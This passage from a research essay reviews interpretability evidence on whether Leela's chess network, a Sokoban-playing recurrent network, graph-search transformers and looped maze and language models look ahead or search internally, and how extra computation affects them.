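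In another position, the network gave its highest probability, 37%, to a move that trapped a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap work, the move's probability fell to 5%. Crude pattern-matching would probably have missed that detail, though they picked these positions to show the network at its best.

Even the Chess960 result is only weak evidence against look-ahead inside the network. A network that followed a few lines of play within its layers would still have to judge the position at the end of each line using what it had learned from ordinary games, so shuffling the pieces would weaken its play too.

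## Look-ahead inside a chess network with fixed compute

A single forward pass gives a flat returns curve whatever its layers do, so the only way to find out what they do is to examine the network's internals. Several researchers have done this with one of Leela's policy networks, which learned by copying the results of tree search. They ran the network without tree search, using a single pass per position, and found that it looks ahead in at least some positions.

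The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token in a language model, so every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head has a weight that sets how much it copies from one to the other. The final score for a move depends only on the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

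### Patching, ablation and probing

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied positions where they thought look-ahead was most likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network got right. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, it should hold some information about the rook's move while it is choosing the knight's.

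Activation patching tests whether the output depends on information stored in a particular place. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle and on a copy with one piece moved or removed so that a different move is best. They then rerun the original puzzle but overwrite one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the right move becomes much less likely, the output depends on information stored at that square in that layer. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that changed the full network's output a lot and the weaker network's output only a little, which should filter out the simplest heuristics.

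They found that the third move's landing square (h4 in the example, counting each side's moves separately) was unusually important. Overwriting it in layer 10 cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

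Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. One head in layer 12 often copies information backward along the line of play, from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and zeroing only the one between these two squares cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

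Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so a "rook head" copies information along ranks and files. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from copying information out of the third move's landing square, except back to the square the piece had come from. When the heads matched the piece making the third move, this cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

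A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching and ablation results show that the network uses the information the probe found. Probe accuracy alone wouldn't show this, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

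The patching result could also be explained by a learned pattern, such as "knight can go to g6 and rook can reach h4", since any such pattern would depend on h4. This explanation is less convincing for the rook heads, because a pattern that includes where a piece will land and what it will attack from there is already a small piece of look-ahead. The bigger limitation is the choice of puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest, and nobody tested quiet positions.

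*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh counting the opponent's replies. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move they were poor, though still better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others, depending on which moves landed on the same square.

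The head in layer 12 also copied information back from the fifth move. It responded to the same arrangements of landing squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses the mechanism. But it mattered most in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a second head in the same layer was more active in the others. A general search procedure would have less need for such specialisation, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

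### Depth as a hidden compute axis

The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, one layer at a time. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move out of every layer of the same network by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing what remained to the output stage. They then had the resulting players compete in a tournament.

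| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The network's Elo by layer is the closest thing to a returns curve for a single forward pass. It rises by 384 over the five layers after layer 0, by only 89 over the next five, and by 1,186 over the last four. The largest gain comes at the end, unlike in chess engines, where returns to search diminish.

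The Elo plateau in the middle layers is misleading, though. Training didn't require the early layers to produce a move, so the Elo figures depend both on what the network has worked out and on how much of that is in a form the output stage can use. By layer 10, the third move's landing square holds information that the first move depends on, but the output stage can't use it there. The head that copies it to the first move's square is in layer 12, where strength starts to climb quickly. This may be only part of the explanation, but the Elo figures alone would suggest that the middle layers contribute very little.

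The climb doesn't show look-ahead either. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the favoured move was a queen move at the input, then a greedy capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9, a positional rook move at layer 12, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. A stack of increasingly good heuristics could produce this sequence too.

Results from a different chess network are another reason not to equate depth with look-ahead. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes the desired rating as an input, so the same weights can play like a weak or a strong player with the same amount of computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and calculated the average depth of those that mattered to a move, weighted by their effect. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average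 deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks of king and queen, and by a little over 0.5 layers for forks by other pieces.

The shift to deeper layers did not grow with puzzle length, although it should have if those layers were used to look further ahead. Relative to the best alternative move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one and 0.12 for mates in three, a difference within the margin of error. Blunders also shifted deeper.

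### Solutions that the last layers discard

On some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in an intermediate layer but chose a wrong move at the output. Sandmann and colleagues called these puzzles "forgotten" and, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line after the right first move.

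When the researchers repeated the patching, ablation and probing on the forgotten puzzles, they got much the same results as on solved ones. The effects were somewhat smaller, and the best probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved ones. This suggests that these hits were not all luck, although some could have been, with so many layers to read from. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads had run, so the network usually lost it in the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each square separately.

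The move the network abandons is usually a sacrifice (87.3% of cases), and its replacement is usually a quiet move (68.3%). Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They scored moves with the handwritten evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish and found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, they added a fixed set of numbers to every square's activations in layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

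On 10,000 general puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, far more than random changes of the same size did. The steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed on 129 it had previously solved. However, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Some of the benefit must therefore come from making the network generally more aggressive, which suits puzzles, rather than from restoring solutions it had already found.

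The training method doesn't directly cause the preference for safe moves. When the researchers ran the kind of search that had produced the network's training data, it gave the right move in forgotten puzzles an average of 93.1% of its visits. Positions like these were probably very rare in training, and playing safe works well in most others.

Finally, they put the tree search back and varied its budget.

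| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles: right first move | Solved puzzles: right first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 78.3% | over 99.99% |
| 128 | 92.0% | over 99.99% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 100% |

The first row is true by construction, because it is how the puzzles were sorted. The other rows come from one program, with the same network and tree search, and the network looks ahead internally on both sets of puzzles. The returns curve is flat on the solved puzzles because the network's first choice is already right, and steep on the forgotten ones because the external search has to recover an answer that the network computed and then dropped. A flat curve or a wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead.

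### How a fixed number of layers can hold a search

Nobody can yet write down the procedure that Leela's layers follow. Researchers have come much closer to doing so for small transformers that find paths through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to take a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and name the next point on a path to the goal. They designed the training graphs so that simple heuristics would fail. The model became nearly perfect, including on cases that required looking up to 20 steps ahead.

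To find out how, they altered individual attention weights and inputs, recorded which changes mattered, and used the results to reconstruct the calculation. For every point, the model keeps a list of the other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges lists. Take a chain of nine points numbered 1 to 9. After the first layer, point 1's list contains point 2. After the second, point 1's list extends to point 3 and point 3's list extends to point 5, so the third layer can merge the two and extend point 1's list to point 5. The fourth layer can extend it to point 9. The reach can double with every layer, and the model does this for all the points in parallel.

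NicholasKees and janus had doubted that a forward pass could contain a search, partly because it allows so few sequential steps. Doubling makes a few steps go a long way. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for any *k* of 3 or more, a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps while searching a graph. That is 5 steps with 5 layers and 4,097 with 15.

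In practice, training often fails to find such a procedure. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did no better. Models learned the task more easily when they could write out the steps of their search, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

The choice of training examples seems to be a large part of the problem. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the related task of telling whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this task on graphs in which no two connected points are more than 3^*L* steps apart. Training on graphs within this limit teaches the model the exact procedure, while training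 on graphs beyond it teaches a heuristic based on how many links each point has.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that training examples can also be too uniform. Their models had to find which arm of a star-shaped graph led to the goal, where all the arms had equal length and started from a central point. Each model trained on a single arm length and got feedback only on its final answer. A small transformer could learn the task for up to three steps, and GPT-4o for up to five. Models that had learned the five-step task could also solve some graphs that needed up to eight steps, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed, so the models could carry out a longer procedure than they could discover. Saparov and colleagues had mixed short and long cases, which lets a model learn one step and then repeat it.

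The path-merging models search, by the definition used here, because they compute where each neighbouring point leads and pick one that leads to the goal. They do this in a fixed number of layers, so their returns curve would be as flat as Leela's.

Chess is much less suited to this method. The graph models receive every point and link as input, whereas a chess network receives one position and has to work out the positions that could follow. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 27,000 ways to play the next three moves, and Leela has only 64 squares to store information about them. Any search inside Leela must therefore be very narrow and use learned heuristics to choose which few lines to follow.

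### One line or several

A network can represent one good line without comparing several, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for comparison. A network could look ahead without searching by following the most promising line and, if it failed, falling back on a move that is usually safe. The star graphs may provide a real example. In Xu and colleagues' small transformer, attention mostly ran along the path from the goal back to the centre. Tracing the correct arm backward gives the right first step without any need to consider the other arms.

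The best evidence of comparison in Leela comes from Cruz, who collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each chosen by the network about half the time. Overwriting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Part of this effect is automatic, because probabilities must add up to 100%, so making one move less likely makes the other more likely. But the result does mean that the score of each first move depends on what comes two moves later in its own line. The head in layer 12 also appeared to copy information back along each line separately.

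If that is right, the network evaluates two options by their consequences and plays the one with the higher score, which is a small search. Minimax also evaluates moves separately before comparing them, so this still counts as search even though the comparison happens only at the output. But the evidence covers only carefully selected puzzles, and Cruz's doubt about pattern matching applies here too. The stricter definition from Hubinger and colleagues also requires the network to represent its objective explicitly, and none of these studies identified such an objective.

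Whether Leela's network searches depends partly on how search is defined, but it is much harder to dispute that the network looks ahead in some positions. Its returns curve would have been flat whether or not it looked ahead.

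## A Sokoban network that improves when made to wait

Unlike Leela's policy network, a network with memory can gain from extra time, because each pass starts from the state left by the previous one. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind found that such a network solved more levels of the puzzle game Sokoban when they made it wait before moving, and they took this as a sign of planning. Several years later, other researchers worked out what the network does with the extra time.

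A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player walks up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and solves the level by getting every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block access to everything beyond it.

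Sokoban is useful for studying the effect of extra computation because mistakes can be permanent. In a maze, a program without a plan can wander until it finds the exit, and a wrong turn adds only a few steps. In Sokoban, the first push can make the level unsolvable, so extra computation should help most before the player has pushed any boxes.

### The idle-step test

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether an ordinary network could learn to plan through trial and error. They rewarded their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and penalized it slightly for every step. They did not give it a model of the game's rules or a search program.

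The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. In the most studied version, three layers update this memory in turn, and each layer combines the numbers at a square with those at neighbouring squares. One pass through the three layers is called a tick, and the network runs three ticks before every move, making nine successive layer updates. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

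Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural marks of planning: a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. They did not want to define planning by its mechanism because they thought it odd to rule out a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly.

The DRC had all three marks. It solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on. When it trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. However, good heuristics could produce the first two marks, and Leela's policy network would lack the third even though it looks ahead.

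To test the third mark, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the unchanged board. Ten idle steps add 90 layers of computation before the first move. The DRC solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels with the extra steps. The team tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 levels, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A plain LSTM, an older kind of network whose memory isn't laid out like the board, did not improve.

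The choice of levels probably made the gain larger. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts, with its memory wiped at every step. The set therefore favours levels where carrying work over from one step to the next helps.

The comparison with the LSTM shows that a network needs more than memory to gain from waiting. But the LSTM compressed the whole board into 200 numbers and was a much weaker player. Even a larger LSTM solved only 74% of ordinary levels. The LSTM may have failed to improve because it had lost information about where things were, a problem that has little to do with search.

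### Better features or a better plan

Idle steps give the network more time to process the board, whether or not it searches. It may take several ticks to compute which squares are dead ends, which boxes are stuck and which targets are free. Better features could then improve the network's heuristics and raise its success rate without it comparing any plans. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy "computed and refined through a series of identical steps", but that description fits feature extraction as well as search.

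Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and looked at which levels benefited from idle steps. Six idle steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and beyond 16 steps the rate dropped slightly. The levels that needed more idle steps tended to have longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with six idle steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier without them than it did with them. Waiting seems to have helped largely by preventing greedy pushes that made the level unsolvable.

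Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes gained extra computing time by moving the player in a circle, back to where it started, without touching a box. It did this even though every step carried a penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing six idle steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

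These results suggest that the player circled because the network needed the computation and did not need the player to be anywhere else on the board. To check, the researchers retrained the network with an explicit "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network used this action in place of circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. Some circles were probably accidents, but most look like a habit that training rewarded. The network's ordinary play therefore already includes some extra computation, and the idle-step test measures only the effect of adding more.

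Solution length predicted the benefit of waiting, but Taufeeque and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between the number of idle steps a level needed and another measure of difficulty, the number of positions an A* search had to examine. This counts against the network running something like A*, but not much against search in general. A* examines positions one at a time, so its count grows with every wrong path it explores. The DRC updates all squares at once and could follow many paths in the same tick, in which case its time would depend mainly on how long the paths are.

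### Reading and rewriting the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself. They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if either happened in the rest of the level.

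They trained probes to answer both questions from the network's memory. For box pushes, a probe that read a three-by-three patch of the middle layer had an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.94 for each direction. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a probe finds most of the real cases with few false alarms.) The same kind of probe scored only 0.40 to 0.42 when it read the board directly, so the probe that read the memory was not working out the pushes by itself. A probe that read a single square of memory did nearly as well as one that read a patch, which supports the guess that the network stores its plan square by square.

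Together, a probe's answers form a map of arrows, which usually connect into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the map change from tick to tick. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the first route ran down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next ticks, a longer route replaced it. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and the network then redirected the box that could go to a different target.

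These are hand-picked examples on hand-made levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often. To measure refinement more generally, Bush and colleagues gave the network five idle steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the plan became a better predictor of what the player later did. This fits a search that improves its plan, but a network that was settling on a bad decision would also become more predictable. The network also solves more levels, which is stronger evidence that the plan gets better.

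Bush and colleagues next tested whether the plan controls the player. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without edits, the network chose the short option. They then edited its memory, writing "never" along the short option and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time in the first set, and pushed the box along the long route 80.6% of the time in the second. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

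The network is harder to control on ordinary levels. On difficult levels from the standard set, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of one push at a time and got the push they wanted in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box against a wall it later had to leave, which suggests that the rest of the plan affects each push.

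Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network during the first fifth of its training. In each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network solved with five idle steps than without them. The two measures rose together, and the network began to refine its plans over time at about the same stage as it began to benefit from waiting. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence alone, but the editing experiments had already shown that the plans affect behaviour.

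### Corridors of different length

A test in Bush and colleagues' appendix comes closest to distinguishing search from better features by behaviour alone. Each level has a corridor with one target at the entrance and a second target and a box at the far end. Another box stands beside the entrance, and the player starts next to it. Pushing that box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The player should instead push the box aside and enter the corridor.

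If the network works backward from the far end of the corridor, a longer corridor should require more idle steps. If idle steps only improved the network's representation of the board, it isn't obvious why length would matter, because the entrance looks the same in every version. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths and recorded how many idle steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

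| Corridor length (squares) | Idle steps needed | Extra ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

The network needed one more idle step for every four squares of corridor. In the longest corridors, the probes showed arrows extending backward from the far end during the idle steps. The planned first push changed once the arrows reached the entrance.

This is better evidence than an ordinary rising curve, because the search hypothesis predicts which levels should need more time, and the prediction could have failed. But it does not rule out explanations other than search. Each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so even a simple signal that there is an unfinished box at the far end of a corridor would take longer to arrive if the corridor were longer. Compute that grows with the depth of a problem is a sign of step-by-step calculation,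 which a network can do without comparing options.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on 200 similar levels. It solved none without idle steps and the vast majority with them. They then left out the idle steps and instead wrote part of the missing plan into the network's memory, for example an arrow leading into the corridor. With suitable choices of layer and strength, this let the network solve levels it would otherwise have failed. So at least in these levels, waiting gives the network a piece of plan that an experimenter can also supply by hand.

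### How routes grow and compete

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights that build the plan as well as the plan's contents. The DRC's memory holds 96 numbers for each square, 32 per layer. A channel is the map formed by one of those numbers across the whole board. The team found that 59 of the 96 channels are maps of future moves. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means the player will push a box on that square to the right.

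Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

The weights between these channels contain part of a transition model, a rule for what state follows from each action. The main weights in a "box right" channel copy a high value one square to the right, where the box would land. Other weights copy it one square to the left, so a route can also grow backward from a target. Weaker weights connect different directions and let a route turn. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop routes from running through them.

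Negative values also let the network abandon a route that leads to a dead end. In one level, a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it, and another route grew from the junction to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through it. In cases from 512 levels, the same edit prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% of the time for channels that store imminent ones.

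The channels for two conflicting box routes suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and competition in four other DRC networks they had trained separately.

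They compare the strength of a route to a value function, because targets strengthen routes, obstacles weaken them and the network takes the stronger route. Unlike the training reward, which penalized every step, a route's strength does not fall with its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects first. To separate the effect of length from that of connecting first, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished routes in memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

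### Whether this is search

The idle-step test identified a network worth examining internally and gave later researchers an effect to explain, though it could not have revealed any of this machinery itself. Those researchers could then test whether the plans they found changed during the wait, whether the plans appeared in training together with the benefit, and whether an edit could replace the extra time. Without the behavioural result, they might have taken a map of future moves for a by-product of good heuristics.

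The reverse inference, that a network which doesn't improve with more time can't plan, fails for this same network. Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier study adapted the DRC to larger boards and tested it on levels where the player has to push boxes through zigzag lanes. The network solved levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones however long it waited. The later study found that it failed because values faded as a route grew, which happened because training on small boards had never required long routes. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 was enough for the network to solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The network therefore had the machinery to plan on these larger levels, even though waiting longer had not helped.

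Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and processes each board from scratch in a single pass, on the same levels. A probe predicted its future box pushes with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for the DRC. The ResNet therefore seems to form a plan even though, like Leela's policy network, it cannot use extra time. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6%, so having to finish the plan in one pass may have hurt its performance.

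Whether the DRC searches is a separate question from whether it plans. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had looked for several complete plans, each with a score, and found none. The later study found that the DRC instead compares pieces of routes, which strengthen or suppress one another across the Sokoban board.

That qualifies as search if partial plans count as options. The network generates several pieces of route, predicts where each push would take the box and whether a wall is in the way, and keeps the piece that wins the competition. The evaluation is crude, covering little more than whether a route connects and how soon. But breadth-first search is plainly a search, and it evaluates no more than that. It extends all routes one step at a time and returns the first to reach the goal.

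Gaps remain. The clearest demonstrations of competition involve two routes for one box on simple levels, but much of Sokoban's difficulty is in choosing the order in which to move several boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what determines when the network switches between boxes. They also report that moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan wins, for no reason they could find.

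Taufeeque and colleagues think that the DRC also meets the stricter definition from Hubinger and colleagues, who call a trained system that meets it a mesa-optimizer. This is more doubtful, because it depends on whether the DRC represents its objective explicitly. The memory does mark the targets, and routes gain strength from them, so it arguably represents the objective of getting boxes onto targets. But the memory doesn't explicitly represent the preference for short routes, which comes only from the speed at which routes grow.

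## Looped networks and filler tokens: extra computation without comparing options

During its idle steps, the Sokoban network extended several routes, and stronger routes suppressed weaker ones. Other procedures gain just as much from extra steps without having alternatives to choose between.

Newton's method for the square root of 2 is about the simplest example of extra computation improving an answer without comparing options. It repeatedly averages a guess with 2 divided by that guess, and the error shrinks very quickly.

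| Steps | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 0.000002 |

Each new error is the square of the old one divided by twice the old guess, so the number of correct digits soon roughly doubles with every step. The method doesn't check that the new guess is better than the old one, because the formula guarantees this from a sensible starting point.

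Long multiplication also takes many steps but involves no choices, because the rules fix each step. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. Someone who stops halfway has no answer, so the returns curve for a single problem jumps from failure to success and then stays flat. A mixed set of problems gives a smoother curve. If ten problems need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 steps, a person with time for 30 steps per problem solves three, and a person with time for 60 solves six. The score rises steadily with time, although solving the problems involves no search.

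### Why a network of fixed depth gains from extra steps

A transformer that answers immediately has to finish its calculation in one forward pass, however long the problem is. This limits it severely when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long series of swaps and asks where each cup ends up. Nobody knows how to solve this for a series of any length in a fixed number of parallel steps, and most complexity theorists believe it can't be done.

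A model can do more serial computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because a result from the last layer can then go back in at the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer's depth caps the number of serial computations it can do without written steps, and that *T* written steps raise this number to *T*. They prove that a transformer with *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can.

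They also trained transformers to track permutations (the cups problem), square a number repeatedly, and evaluate a logic circuit. Models that answered immediately needed many layers or failed altogether, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few. All three tasks follow a fixed procedure with no choices to make, so written steps can produce a large gain without search.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the benefit of chain of thought depends on the number of steps. The results describe idealised transformers and rest partly on standard but unproven conjectures.

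| Steps written, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel steps |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most |
| About *n* | Also anything that requires tracking a fixed set of states, such as the order of five cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

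The last row includes both searches, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a graph, and long multiplication. Extra steps allow a network to run either kind of procedure, so we can't tell from a gain from them which kind it runs.

### Maze networks that run longer

A network can also get extra steps without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues trained looped networks on small mazes and on prefix sums, then tested them on larger problems. In the prefix-sum task, the network outputs, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This needs only a scan from left to right, but a maze seems to call for exploring. The maze networks solved about half of the large mazes, and more when the researchers ran them for longer.

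In 2022 Bansal and colleagues improved the design by feeding the maze back in at every repetition, so that the network always had access to the original problem. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested the resulting network in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). It had been trained only on mazes of 9 by 9 squares, but with 3,000 repetitions it solved every test maze, including 100 mazes of 99 by 99.

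This looks like a network that explores paths and needs longer when there are more of them. But there is a way to solve such mazes without following any path, called dead-end filling:

1. Find every open square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal.
2. Fill those squares in.
3. Repeat until no such squares remain.

In a maze without loops, filling in the dead ends leaves only the solution open. Whether a square gets filled depends only on its neighbours, and the method never compares two routes. Larger mazes take longer because their dead ends are longer. A side corridor of 12 squares takes 12 rounds to fill.

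Mazes with loops can show whether the network fills dead ends or explores paths. Dead-end filling never removes a square on a loop, because the square always has at least two open neighbours, whereas a program that explored paths would still find a way through. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, the network's accuracy fell sharply, and its wrong answers still contained the loops. Running it for more than 30 repetitions did not help. Across 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes.

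The networks don't always match dead-end filling. When the start had several open neighbours, which never happened in training, their accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Even matching outputs wouldn't prove that the networks follow the same steps. *NeuralSolver* (2024) provides some evidence that such networks do. It tracked the changing state of another looped maze network, which seemed to work inward from the dead ends. Knutson and colleagues also retrained their networks on mazes that included loops. Accuracy improved overall, but the networks got worse at larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify the procedure the networks followed.

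For the original network, though, a local rule explains the results much better than exploration does. The network's returns curve rises on mazes that elimination can solve and goes flat on mazes with a choice between routes. Someone who tested it only on mazes without loops would have seen a steep curve and could easily have credited it to search.

### Looped language models

Geiping and colleagues applied the same idea to language in 2025 with their model Huginn. *LoopCD* (2026) describes Huginn as having two opening layers, four layers that it runs 32 times, and two closing layers. It therefore stores the weights of 8 layers but runs 132 layers of computation (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn's scores on reasoning benchmarks improved with up to 50 loops.

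Newer looped models include Ouro, which *Looped World Models* (2026) credits with getting the performance of a conventional model two to three times its size. Some designs loop until the network's state stops changing, as *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes, which is also when one would stop Newton's method. (Bansal's maze network usually never settles. On most mazes its state ends up flipping between two points while its answer stays correct.)

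*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) cites work in which a looped model nearly matched a deeper one on reasoning but not on memorisation. This makes sense if loops supply serial steps, since running the same weights again adds steps but no stored facts. Searches and fixed calculations both need serial steps, so the result does little to show whether the model is searching. The paper also cites two projects that found no gain from adding loops to conventionally trained models. A model may therefore fail to improve with more loops only because it wasn't trained to use them.

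### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. The model still runs a forward pass for every dot, and later tokens can use the activations stored there. But the experimenter usually supplies the dots, so the model's output isn't fed back in as input, as it is when a model writes its own reasoning. Filler gives a model more room for parallel work, but not the longer chain of steps that loops provide.

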